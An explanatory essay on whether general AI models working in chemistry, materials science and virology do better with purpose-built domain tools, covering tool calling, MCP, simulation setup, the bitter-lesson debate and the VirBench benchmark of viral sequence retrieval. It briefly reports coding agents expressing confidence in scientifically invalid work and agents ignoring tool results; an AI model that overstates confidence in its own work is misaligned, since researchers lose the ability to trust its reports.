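# General AI models and domain software in specialised scientific work

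## What an AI model has to work with in a scientific task

Chemists, materials researchers and biomedical scientists do much of their daily work in specialised software. They look up compounds in databases, run simulators that calculate how atoms move, and control instruments through programs that came with the hardware. Developers wrote nearly all of this software for human users with some training, who could ask a colleague and would notice when a number looked wrong.

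General AI models now do some of the same work. A general model is a large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, trained on a very wide range of text and code. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a specialist model. Researchers disagree about whether a general model can operate scientific software with only what it learned in training and an ordinary computer, or whether people must first build it an interface, meaning functions it can call and instructions for calling them. The question matters because interfaces take specialist labour to build and maintain. The answer may well differ between tasks such as looking up a gene and steering a microscope.

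Everything a model knows before it looks anything up is held in its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), models have plenty of explicit knowledge, the sort found in papers and textbooks, but lack tacit knowledge, such as the craft of getting cells to grow or a simulation to run properly.

### Three settings

A model can meet a scientific task in three settings, and a result means little until one knows which of them the experimenters used.

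A model without tools takes in text and answers in text, using only its weights. Where the weights don't hold the answer, the model has to guess or respond that it has no answer.

On a general computer, the model has a shell (a window for typed commands) and perhaps web access, and it can install packages and write and run code. Nothing on the machine is made for the field. The model usually works as an agent, running in a loop where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again.

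A domain tool is a function made for one scientific job, such as predicting a reaction or querying a virus database. A domain interface is a set of domain tools together with the documentation, default settings and limits that let an agent use them. The people who build the interface do some of the work in advance. The Kempner Institute's *From Models to Scientists* describes ToolUniverse, a large domain interface that gives models access to more than six hundred scientific tools, including databases, simulators and machine-learning models.

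A general computer and a domain interface differ less than they seem to. Much scientific software is free, so an agent on a general computer can often install the same package that a domain tool wraps. But the model then has to write the connecting code during the task, whereas a domain interface comes with code that someone who knows the field wrote earlier and had time to test.

People who argue about "the model alone" often don't specify whether they mean only the weights or a model with a general computer. *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (2026), by a developer of simulation software at Rowan, defends giving models scientific tools against two opposing positions. Some people expect AI to write its own tools and simulations, while others expect it to reason from first principles and skip simulation. The first position requires a general computer and the second requires little beyond the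 weights, so evidence against one may not count against the other. For example, a model that misremembers a melting point might still have written a script to check it if it had been given a computer. And an agent that gets the right energy by installing a quantum chemistry package hasn't reasoned to the answer from first principles.

The term "base model" is similarly confusing. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models through tasks in eight scientific domains and concluded that the base model determines performance far more than the program around it does. They mean the general language model inside the agent. "Underlying model" is a safer name for this, since "base model" elsewhere means a model before fine-tuning. The agents had tools throughout, so the comparison does not show how the same models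 would perform without them.

### One tool call, step by step

A chemist might ask for the structure and melting point of ibuprofen. A programmer might write a function, `compound_lookup`, to answer such questions from a database.

The model receives a text description of the function along with the question. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* sets out a format for this description, with a name, a plain account of what the tool does and when to use it, and an input schema, which formally lists the arguments and their types. For `compound_lookup`, the schema might require a compound's name and allow a choice of units. The model can't see the code or the database behind the function, only this description. If the description doesn't say that some of the melting points are computer predictions, the model will probably treat them as measurements.

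The model then either answers directly or writes a short structured request for a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude's request contains the tool's name, the input (here "ibuprofen") and an identifier for matching the result to the request later. Nothing has happened in the database yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself; other code reads the request, runs the function and puts the result into the conversation.

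A tool call returns more text, such as a structure and a temperature, or an error message that the model can use to correct the call. The model then rereads the conversation with the result added at the end, and either makes another call or gives a final answer. It does not have to use the result. Ríos-García and colleagues found that in 68% of their runs the agent ignored a result at least once. They tested models from 2024 and 2025. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also did the labelling for this count, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

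An agent on a general computer goes through the same loop. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists the shell, the text editor, code execution and web search as tools, so an agent that people describe as working "without tools" is still making tool calls constantly. The difference is that a shell accepts any command the model can write, while `compound_lookup` accepts only a name and a unit.

The scaffold is the program that carries messages between the model and its tools. It formats the prompts, passes on the tool calls, adds each result to the history and repeats the loop until some condition ends the run. Many developers call it a "harness", and usage varies enough that Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to clarify the terms. Anthropic's advice on evaluation points out that a test of "an agent" tests the scaffold and the model together.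 It is easy to forget the scaffold's part when reading a score.

Scaffolds can also give an agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* likens writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Under the open Agent Skills format, the agent first loads only each skill's name and description. It reads the full instructions when a task matches, and opens other files or runs scripts as needed, so it can have many skills available without much extra text to read. A skill for melting points might include instructions to prefer measured values and to check which form of the compound a record describes. The Google DeepMind researchers find this sort of craft knowledge missing from the weights, and they see skills as a way to pass some of it on.

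The scripts in a skill are also useful because they are deterministic, meaning that they give the same output every time for the same input and the same state of the data. A model that writes its own code may write it differently from one run to the next. Skills can also give a model access to specialist software. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic, NVIDIA Move AI Agents Deeper into Scientific Workflows* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Science uses skills from an Nvidia toolkit to reach life-science models such as OpenFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules.

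The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which AI applications call outside software and data sources. The owner of a database can write a single MCP server, a program that offers tools, and any application that supports MCP can use it, so each application doesn't need its own connector for each database. The application opens one client per server. The client retrieves the server's list of tools and later sends the server the model's calls. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) team counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. This shows that the standard has become common in software generally, but it is little evidence of its use in laboratories.

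The version released that month made the protocol stateless, meaning that every request carries all the information the server needs to process it. If a server has to keep track of something between calls, it can give the model an explicit handle to pass back as an argument. An extension does the same for long jobs, so an application can submit a simulation, check its progress and collect the result when it is ready. MCP standardises only the messages, so a server can comply fully with it and still offer a badly described function that returns the wrong compound.

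### One question in all three settings

Ibuprofen is a good test case because its melting point is easy to get wrong. The molecule exists in two mirror-image forms. The ordinary drug is an equal mixture of both and melts at about 76 °C, while the pure active form melts at a little over 50 °C.

Working from its weights alone, a current model will very likely get the structure of ibuprofen right, since the drug appears in an enormous number of documents. It would probably write the structure in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters: `CC(C)Cc1ccc(cc1)C(C)C(=O)O`. Rarer compounds are harder, and a model cannot remember a compound first made after its training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, that SMILES leaves a molecule's branches and rings implicit, so a model has to reconstruct them from the order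 of the characters. The tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads, can also split the symbol for chlorine in two or scatter the marks that record handedness. In SMILES, the two mirror forms of ibuprofen differ by a single "@". A model that drops a carbon or an "@" has written a different but possible substance, and with only its weights it has no database to check the result against.

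On a general computer, the agent can write a script that sends the compound's name to a public database such as PubChem, reads the record and passes the structure to RDKit, an open-source chemistry package. If the structure string has a mismatched ring, the script produces an error that the agent can see and fix. Other mistakes produce no error. A search for "ibuprofen" might return the mixture, the pure form and the sodium salt, and the script might take whichever comes first. The melting point might be in a free-text field with values from several contributors, some in Fahrenheit, and a script that takes the first number could report that ibuprofen melts at 169 degrees. The agent might also write a different script on the next run and get a different answer. Anthropic sees this as a general problem in biology, where agents often have no dependable, deterministic way to get data even when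 a scientist states the request clearly.

With a domain interface, the agent makes one call to `compound_lookup`. The function matches the name to a record, converts the units and attaches the source of the value, all by rules its developer chose. A bad rule gives every user the same wrong answer every time. For example, if the function ignores handedness by default, which is sensible for many searches, it will report 76 °C for the pure form as well, and the answer will look just like a correct one. The agent can also pass the wrong argument, or skip the call because the answer it remembers seems good enough. When the database's format changes, an agent on a general computer can read the new documentation and rewrite its script, but `compound_lookup` stays broken until somebody repairs it, although an agent that also has a shell can query the database without it.

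### From DENDRAL to the first language-model agents

Writing expert knowledge into a program by hand is one of the oldest approaches to AI in science. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi started at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of an organic molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into when electrons hit it. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes how the program first listed the chemical groups that the spectrum suggested or ruled out, then generated every plausible structure that fitted those lists. It predicted a spectrum for each structure, discarded the structures whose spectra clashed with the data and ranked the rest. To supply the chemistry, a programmer sat at a teletype with a chemist for an hour or two, turned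 the chemist's remarks about how ketones break apart into code, and found out at the next session what they had misunderstood. In a small trial, the program took two to five minutes per problem where chemists took fifteen to forty, and specialists who the team admitted were sympathetic put it on a level with graduate students and postdoctoral fellows in its narrow domain. Getting the knowledge into the program was one of the biggest bottlenecks. In *How DENDRAL was conceived and born*, Lederberg (1987) recalled weekly meetings that produced a dozen new ideas, each of which would take weeks to put into tested code. This remained the limiting factor even after Buchanan had moved the rules into a table that was easier to edit.

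To get around this problem, Lederberg's group often discussed having the program learn its expertise from the world's published books. Large language models come close to that, and the first chemistry agents built on them appeared in 2023. ChemCrow joined a general model to tools for looking up structures, calculating properties, predicting reactions and planning syntheses, and Coscientist extended this approach towards laboratory equipment. Li and colleagues trace this style of control to ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Nobody had to explain chemical concepts such as ketones to these systems line by line, but people still built the tools by hand. The agents' reasoning is also harder to check than DENDRAL's. Lederberg insisted that DENDRAL discard no branch of its search without a reason the chemist could see. Ríos-García and colleagues observe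 that the reasoning of a language-model agent is largely closed to that kind of inspection, though its tool calls leave a record that a chemist can read.

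## The arguments for and against building domain interfaces

DENDRAL's programmers spent years putting chemistry into code by hand, and the people who build tools for today's agents do a version of the same work. In *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (June 2026), Corin Wagen argues that they should continue and gives four reasons for connecting models to scientific software. The tools store choices that experts have already made, provide an outside check on a model's reasoning, calculate more cheaply than a large model can, and leave a record of calls that people can audit. Wagen is the chief executive of Rowan, which provides molecular design and simulation tools for scientists, according to its investor Pillar VC. Some of Rowan's customers build AI agents on those tools, so Wagen has a commercial interest in the conclusion and admits to some bias.

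A good argument for using simulators may not justify building interfaces to them, because an agent on a general-purpose computer can often install the simulators itself.

### Simulating a protein with a drug in it

Wagen's main example is a molecular dynamics simulation, which calculates how a protein and a drug molecule bound to it move over time. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Each step usually covers about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating 100 nanoseconds takes about fifty million steps. Drug designers run these simulations to see, for instance, whether a candidate drug stays in its pocket on the protein or drifts out.

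The agent starts from a PDB file, which lists the atoms in a protein structure and their coordinates. Most of these structures come from X-ray crystallography and aren't ready to simulate. They usually lack hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen barely scatters X-rays. For most of the protein, ordinary chemistry determines where the hydrogens go. But the amino acid histidine can carry a hydrogen on either of two nitrogens, or on both, and if a histidine sits next to the drug, where its hydrogens are placed can determine whether the two attract each other.

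The file may also lack some residues, the amino acid units that make up the chain. Flexible loops appear blurred in crystal data, so someone has to build the missing loop or decide that it is far enough from the drug to leave out. The crystal also contains leftovers from growing it, such as glycerol or sulfate. Those should be removed, but a zinc ion that the protein needs should stay, and a script that deletes everything except the protein and drug will delete the zinc too.

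The program next needs a force field, the formula and fitted constants from which it calculates the forces. The force field treats a chemical bond roughly as a spring with energy k(r − r₀)², where k is the bond's stiffness, r its length and r₀ its natural length. Other terms cover angles, twists, electric charges, and the attraction and repulsion between unbonded atoms. Researchers have published constants for the standard amino acids and several models of water. A new drug molecule has none, so someone has to parameterise it by giving each atom a charge and each bond a stiffness, usually by analogy with known molecules. This requires the drug's topology (which atoms bond to which) and its overall charge, which a PDB file often leaves unclear. The constants for protein, drug and water must also be compatible.

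Setting up the simulation also involves choosing the physical conditions. The thermodynamic ensemble specifies which quantities stay fixed, such as volume and temperature, or pressure and temperature. A thermostat keeps the temperature steady by coupling the atoms to an imaginary heat bath, and a barostat keeps the pressure steady by resizing the box of water around the protein. If the thermostat is too strong, the average temperature can look right while the atoms move too slowly.

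Before collecting data, researchers must equilibrate the system, which means running the simulation until the water has settled around the protein and the temperature and pressure have levelled off. If this period is too short, the results partly reflect the artificial starting arrangement. Two runs that begin with slightly different atomic velocities soon diverge, so careful researchers run several replicates. A drug that leaves its pocket in one run might stay there in the next four. Researchers also have to decide what to measure, preferably before seeing which measurement gives the result they want.

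Current models know most of this. Wagen grants that they are quite competent at such problems and often reach good answers if they have time to correct themselves, but objects that they start each problem like someone new to the job and use up time and tokens (the units of text users pay for) trying out parameters. That becomes a burden when the simulation is one step among many. Wagen imagines an agent that screens compounds, simulates how they bind, scores their interactions and proposes twenty new ones. If such a chain has five steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 59% of the time.

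A ready-made tool settles these choices in advance, but developers settle them differently. The setup script *One-click-to-config-a-protein-ligand-MD-system (OCPLS)* (2025) applies a force field called AMBER99-ILDN to the protein, GAFF2 to the drug and the TIP3P model to the water, and prepares a run of 100 nanoseconds. In OpenEye's *How-To Guide for the Short Trajectory MD with Analysis Floe*, the default run lasts 6 nanoseconds. prepmd's *Running MD simulations with runmd* describes a program that by default uses no water molecules, only a formula that imitates their average effect. Each default may be sensible for its purpose, and OpenEye's tool is explicitly for short simulations. But an agent that calls whichever tool it finds could get a run seventeen times longer or shorter for reasons unrelated to its question. The expertise built into a tool helps only if the developer has also written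 down what the defaults are for.

Some choices can't be built into a tool because they depend on the particular case. UiTM's *Automatic protein–ligand workflow*, a pipeline at a Malaysian university, runs everything from parameterising the drug to analysing the results, but it requires one human review. A person has to confirm the drug's identity, charge and handedness, which helper molecules to keep, and whether to build missing loops. An agent with only a shell has no such review unless somebody adds one.

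### Scattered data and unwritten rules

In materials science, the difficulty starts earlier, with finding and combining data. Researchers work with metals, ceramics, polymers, semiconductors and composites. *A survey of agentic materials science and engineering* (2026) describes their simulations, at scales from the quantum to the continuum, and their measurements from diffraction, spectroscopy and electron microscopy. The data come in different formats, and numbers with the same label may not be comparable. For example, the usual quantum calculation underestimates a semiconductor's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. A specialist knows not to mix calculated and measured band gaps in one column, but an agent could not tell from the numbers alone which were calculated and which were measured.

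Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) presented *HoneyComb*, which they believed was the first language-model agent system for materials science. They argued that databases lag behind research, that much of the valuable data and software isn't open source, and that building a tool takes expert knowledge. They collected 38,469 entries from papers, textbooks, datasets and other sources into one knowledge base. For the calculations, a model such as GPT-4 wrote a Python function for each training question, people verified each function, and the model then split the functions into reusable parts. So even in 2024 the model could write much of the code, but people who could tell whether it was right were scarce.

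Biomedical data and tools are at least as scattered. When FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for science, launched its platform in 2025, it complained about 38 million papers, more than 500,000 clinical trials and thousands of specialised tools, as quoted in *Science & Research Agents*. Unwritten conventions may cause worse errors than scattered data, because code that ignores them still runs. K-Dense's *Your AI Assistant Reasons Like a Generalist. Science Needs a Specialist* gives the example of single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity in individual cells. A general model will filter the cells, group them and draw a figure that looks publishable, but it may not have corrected for ambient RNA (loose genetic material from broken cells), removed doublets (two cells read as one) or accounted for differences between batches.

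K-Dense is a vendor, so its account isn't neutral. Its remedy is a set of 503 free written profiles, each describing how a specialist in one field reasons, rather than a software tool. If a page of text is enough to prevent the mistake, the agent needed the expert's knowledge but perhaps no new software.

Other conventions are private. Andrew White, a co-author of ChemCrow, co-founded FutureHouse and its commercial offshoot Edison Scientific. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Automating Science* (2026), he says that some of Edison's customers never impute data (fill in missing values with estimates), while others do so routinely. A model can't learn from public text which convention a particular customer follows. White adds that human analysts agree only about 70% of the time on FutureHouse's bioinformatics test. An interface that enforces one convention is useful because it makes results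 comparable, but it can't make a disputed convention correct.

### Checks, costs and records

Wagen argues for outside checks because language models mostly work with text, while molecules are three-dimensional. An agent may conclude that a molecule fits a pocket on a protein, and a docking program, which searches for a way to place the molecule there, can show that it doesn't. OpenAI's case studies of coding agents in scientific computing support the need for such checks. The agents handled specific requests well but couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically valid, and they often expressed confidence anyway. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind goes further in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, attributing the real breakthroughs to pairing a generative model with an evaluator made for the field.

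However, a check is only as reliable as the program that performs it. Wagen concedes that docking is poor at predicting how strongly a drug binds, though fairly good at spotting a molecule that is too big. Rowan's product notes, *Well-Prepared Proteins and How to Use Them*, add that docking will often find some way to place a molecule when a user asks for one. Rowan therefore also offers a calculation of the interaction energy, which helps to expose bad placements. An agent that took the first placement as confirmation would become more confident without being better informed. Ríos-García and colleagues also found that agents often ignore tool results, so even a reliable check may not help.

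One argument for domain interfaces is efficiency. Chemists identify molecules partly by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which produces a spectrum of peaks. Wagen reports that Claude can predict where the peaks fall about as accurately as two standard commercial packages, but would still rather give Claude a small dedicated predictor. Such a program runs quickly, and its owners can refit it as new data arrive, while the large model is used to work backwards from a spectrum to a structure.

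Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes a similar view in the interview *How to Build the Future* (2026). He doubts that running large models will ever be essentially free, since people will use whatever capacity they can get. He says "We don't need Gemini to do protein folding" and thinks general models will probably call systems like AlphaFold as separate tools, because putting all that protein data into a general model would harm its language skills.

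The remaining argument for domain interfaces is that they make an agent's work easier to oversee. A chemist who sees that an agent ran a torsion scan, which calculates a molecule's energy as one bond rotates, understands at once what the agent was trying to find out. Some drug companies already put every molecule their chemists design through a fixed set of simulations, so if the agent uses the same set, its choices are easy to compare with theirs. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that a shell command reaches the scaffold as a string of text, in the same form whether it lists a folder or deletes one. A call to a dedicated tool has labelled arguments, so the scaffold can log it, replay it or hold it until a person approves.

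### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building domain interfaces comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The essay predates language-model agents and doesn't mention scientific software. Sutton reviews seventy years of AI research and finds that methods built on human knowledge repeatedly lost to methods based on search and learning. Chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those built on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed features.

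Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and general methods that can use more computation do better. The hand-coded knowledge may even hold the system back by making it more complicated. Sutton wants "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", whereas DENDRAL contained what its chemists had discovered.

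Wagen says that people rarely state the opposing view outright for science, but White comes close, and criticises simulators as well as interfaces. In the Latent Space interview, White calls molecular dynamics overrated, and density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum method for materials, perhaps even more so. Researchers who simulate water with DFT set the temperature to 330 kelvin, about 57 °C, to reproduce water at room temperature, and White takes such adjustments as a sign that the method isn't really working from first principles. The calculations also leave out the impurities and irregular boundaries of real catalysts. White's best evidence is protein folding. D. E. Shaw Research built special chips to fold proteins by simulation, with funding that White considers comparable to DeepMind's, and AlphaFold beat that approach by learning from experimental structures. The founders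 of Chai Discovery make the same case for drug design in Sequoia Capital's *Chai Discovery's Bitter Lesson*, arguing that a model with enough data and computation learns what a hand-built pipeline can't capture.

John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, draws nearly the reverse conclusion from it, calling AlphaFold 2 "the opposite" of the bitter lesson as people try to apply it (Machine Learning Street Talk, *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left*, 2026). When another laboratory retrained AlphaFold 2 on 1% of the known protein structures, it still beat AlphaFold 1, so the specialist ideas in its design helped about as much as a hundredfold increase in data. This matters in science because data are expensive, and one protein structure could take a year and around $100,000.

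White and Jumper can both be right, because learning from experiments beat simulation from physics, and AlphaFold did this with many ideas about proteins built into its design. But neither account is an argument against giving tools to general models, since AlphaFold is itself a specialist program that a general model has to call. The company's internal version of Kosmos, White's own agent, can use protein-design software.

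White's criticism of interfaces is a separate matter, and I find no equally good reply to it in Jumper's account.

FutureHouse expected to need automated laboratories, a single store for all the papers and a programming interface around everything. Then the models improved, and the team found that the models needed much less help. An agent can, for example, email a contract laboratory or watch a video of a person doing the experiment. White now says that the team mostly over-engineered.

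### Models that write their own tools

In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue against ready-made tool libraries more bluntly than White does. They say that scientific functions are too scattered for anyone to collect them all, and that no fixed library can include everything new problems will require. Their agent starts with an empty library. It splits a question into operations, searches for a function whose description is close enough, and writes a new one if it finds none. A verifier checks that the new function has valid syntax, runs and makes sense for the field. The system then splits the function into smaller reusable pieces, rejects near-duplicates and, once the library is full, drops the pieces it seldom uses.

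Lu and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier tool-using systems on three sets of scientific questions, mostly with GPT-3.5-turbo, a very weak model by current standards. A stronger model should write better functions. But the questions were calculations with known numerical answers, and the 925 functions in the published library were selected because they helped to reach those answers. A researcher working on a new protein has no known answer to check against. In Wagen's example, the code would pass a syntax check and run whether or not the force field was a good choice.

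Repairing existing scientific software is also harder for agents than general programming. On the benchmark *SWE-bench Science* (2026), the best agent solved 47.9% of the tasks as of August 2026, while leading agents solved over 85% on a well-known set of general software problems. The two sets may differ in difficulty as well as subject, and newer models will probably do better, so the gap may change.

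Interfaces can also limit a capable model. A function like `compound_lookup`, which accepts only a name and a unit, can't find every compound that melts below 50 °C, even if the database behind it could answer in a second. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on a web-browsing test rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could write code to filter the results of its own tools. Workarounds built for one model can also become unnecessary with a later one. Anthropic describes adding resets to an agent because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared the limit of its context window. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became unnecessary overhead.

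Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) borrow Sutton's phrase for a narrower point in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. They compared two ways for a model to call tools: the usual structured requests, and scripts that call the tools as Python functions. Scripts did at least as well for 11 of 14 models on a general test of tool use. The models had the same kind of tools either way, so the result is evidence for letting a model combine tools freely, but not for taking them away.

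### What better models would change

If a future model made every choice in the protein simulation as well as the best specialist, it would no longer need a tool to supply public expertise, and that part of Wagen's case would fail. It would still need to be given private conventions, though a written skill could carry many of them. Its choices would also have to be repeatable, because two good force fields can give different numbers and a project that compares 500 compounds needs the same one throughout. The agent could write one script and reuse it, but that script would be a small domain tool, and the dispute would then be about whether people or agents should write such software.

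Better models would still need outside checks. White expects even a much stronger model to propose only a slightly cleverer first experiment, after which someone would still have to take measurements. But better models would weaken the case for a ready-made interface to those checks, since they could install and run the docking program themselves. It would still be better for them to use an existing program, because an agent that gets a molecule's charge wrong may repeat the mistake in any checking code it writes.

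The cost argument for interfaces holds however capable models become, as long as a large model costs more to run than a small program. But most of the saving comes from using the program, and an interface only reduces the cost of setting it up. If an agent spends $5 setting up a simulation and an interface cuts this to $1, an interface that costs $20,000 a year to maintain would break even at 5,000 runs a year. On cost alone, interfaces therefore make most sense for routine jobs. Cheaper models would raise the number of runs needed to break even.

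The audit argument is probably the strongest, since people have more reason to want a readable record when an agent does more without them. Anthropic points out that a second model can read shell commands and judge whether they are safe, which reduces the need for dedicated tools. It recommends this only for tasks where users trust the general direction, and still considers dedicated tools useful for some high-stakes actions. A laboratory might accept a shell for analysing a spreadsheet but require a dedicated tool for heating a reactor.

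The strongest evidence against building domain interfaces would be a series of comparisons in which a model on a general computer matched the same model with a domain interface on accuracy, cost and variation between repeated runs. Researchers have tried such a comparison on retrieving records from a virus database. One tie would be weak evidence, because the task might be easy or the interface bad. It would be much stronger evidence if the interface's advantage shrank with each generation of models, especially if interfaces began to lower scores.

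The case against building interfaces would be weaker if the gap stayed the same size through several generations of models, or if agents with a shell kept producing simulations that ran smoothly but used the wrong charge or left out a zinc ion. The bolder claim, that models will write their own simulators, is easier to test. One test is to give an agent a shell and ask for a protein simulation without specifying the method. If strong models keep installing an established package such as GROMACS instead of writing their own, that would count against the bolder claim but would not weaken the case against building interfaces.

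## Retrieving data from scientific databases

Many virology projects begin with a search for genetic sequences on NCBI Virus, a website of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. An experienced person can do the search in a few clicks, but a program can't easily do the same, so the site is a good place to compare an agent on a general computer with the same agent using a domain tool. To make that comparison, Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, wrote gget virus, a tool that reproduces the website's searches, and VirBench, a benchmark that measures how much the tool helps.

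### Why programs struggle with NCBI Virus

NCBI Virus is a portal that provides a single search page for several databases, including GenBank, which holds everything laboratories submit, and RefSeq, a smaller set of annotated reference sequences. Programs have to access these databases through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept requests in a fixed format. NCBI offers several APIs, but none has all the filters on the web page.

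One VirBench query covers the early months of the West African Ebola epidemic. The target is Zaire ebolavirus sequences collected from human patients in Africa between 1 January and 20 June 2014. Each sequence must be at least 15,200 bases long, have at most 1,900 ambiguous characters (positions where the base is unknown), and not come from a virus grown in a laboratory. In the browser, this search takes seven settings. NCBI's main API for viruses can apply two of them, host and location. For the other five, a program has to download more records than it needs and filter them using the metadata, the descriptive fields attached to each sequence.

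A search on the web page returns 47 human viral sequences from Switzerland released before 2000. The API has no filter for the latest release date, so a program would have to download an estimated 186,208 records, about 5 gigabytes, to find them. When Nasri and colleagues tried this, the request failed with an internal error.

The metadata are also inconsistent. Three influenza A sequences match a VirBench query for Korea, but their location field is empty, their region field contains only "Asia", and the country appears only in the virus's name, A/Korea/426/1968(H2N2). A script that checks the location field misses these sequences, although the web page finds them. The page also moves the start date one day earlier and leaves out the last day of the range, so anyone who wants all of 2025 has to enter 2 January 2025 to 1 January 2026. Laura Luebbert, one of the researchers, writes in an essay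 on Anthropic's website that virology laboratories pass around long lists of such filter settings for people to reproduce by hand.

### What VirBench measured

The researchers ran 120 queries by hand on the web page and used the number of matching sequences as the correct answer for each. The queries cover 40 pathogens and use between one and nine filters, with a median of six. The counts range from 0 to 3,226, with a median of 22. Fifty-eight of the queries came from a diagnostics team that often uses them when designing tests for infections. Nearly all set a latest release date so that new submissions don't change the answer.

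Six agents attempted every query three times, and an answer was marked correct only if the count was exactly right. Four of the agents were general models with web search and a Python environment. The other two were Edison Analysis, a commercial data-analysis agent, and Biomni, a biomedical agent with a large collection of tools, running on Claude Sonnet 4. In the second condition, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to use gget virus and supplied documentation they had adapted for agents.

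| Agent | Accuracy without gget virus | Accuracy with gget virus | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% | 75.9 |
| Biomni (on Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% | 67.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% | 8.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 with the tool did slightly better than GPT-5.5 without it. Luebbert takes this as good news for laboratories that can't afford the newest model.

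Without the tool, accuracy fell sharply once a query had more than three or four filters. Agents undercounted when they stopped before retrieving all of a long result. The API returns at most 1,000 records per request, and NCBI holds more than 1.5 million for influenza A, so a complete download takes over 1,500 requests. Agents overcounted when they applied a filter wrongly or not at all.

Biomni had many tools but lacked the right one for this task, and it scored only 5.6 points higher than plain Claude Sonnet 4, which has the same underlying model. When both had gget virus, Biomni scored slightly lower. Their scaffolds also differ, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the tools, but it suggests that a large general toolset is a poor substitute for the one tool a task requires.

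### One Ebola query, three answers

The Ebola query should return 266 sequences. Without gget virus, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, then 15, then 5 when given the same prompt three times.

VirBench measures this sort of behaviour in two ways. Stability is 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ is the mean of the three counts and σ their standard deviation. Here μ is 42 and σ about 45, so stability is about 0.48. It would be 1 if all three counts agreed, and Nasri and colleagues treat 0.5, where σ equals μ, as the mark of major instability. The error measure is log₁₀(MAE + 1), where MAE is the mean absolute error, the average distance from the correct count. The three answers were 160, 251 and 261 records short, which gives an MAE of 224 and a score of about 2.35. The logarithm keeps a few very large errors from dominating the average. Over the whole benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.66, equivalent to missing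 by about 45 records, and gget virus reduced the scores of all the older systems to between 0.18 and 0.23, equivalent to missing by less than one record.

Stability measures only whether an agent's answers to the same query are consistent. GPT-5.5 without the tool had a stability that rounded to 1.00, yet almost 9% of its answers were wrong. Most of its mistakes must therefore have been the same, or nearly the same, each time, so a user who reran a query to check a surprising number would seldom discover the error.

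Luebbert's team then used the Ebola sequences to estimate when the outbreak started. They built phylogenetic trees, which group sequences by the mutations they share. Because mutations build up at a roughly steady rate, the differences between sequences show about how long ago their most recent common ancestor existed. The sequences collected by hand gave an estimate of January 2014, which agrees with earlier studies, but one of the agent's three sets gave 1922.

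The 1922 date is obviously wrong. The set of 106 sequences is more worrying, because its tree looked reasonable and dated the ancestor to April 2014. The set contained no sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic began, so the tree could only date the common ancestor of the viruses sampled elsewhere, which is younger than the ancestor of the whole epidemic. A researcher who had only this tree could underestimate by weeks how long the virus had been spreading.

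The team also checked whether the virus had mutated at the places where two antibody treatments attach to it. The agent's first set of sequences gave nearly the same results as the manual search. Its second set missed most of the mutated positions, and its third showed different ones.

### How gget virus works

gget virus makes its requests in an order that avoids downloading sequences it will later discard. Suppose a user asks for HIV-1 sequences that were released by 31 August 2025, are at least 1,000 bases long, contain the gag polyprotein and are proviral, meaning that the virus had inserted its genome into a host cell's DNA. The API can't apply any of these four filters, and NCBI holds more than 1.3 million HIV-1 records.

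The tool first requests only metadata from the API, and would let the server apply any filters it supports. It then applies the date and length filters on the user's computer. The metadata don't show which proteins a sequence contains or whether it is proviral, so the tool fetches the full GenBank records for the remaining sequences and checks those. It downloads the sequences only after these checks. The user receives 309 records, about 2.3 megabytes, instead of the 5.2 gigabytes the API alone would have delivered.

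For SARS-CoV-2 and influenza A, the tool uses ready-made packages that NCBI keeps for fast download. If the server fails on a filter, the tool removes it and applies it locally afterwards. The tool searches for locations in several fields, including the virus's name, which is how it finds the Korean sequences.

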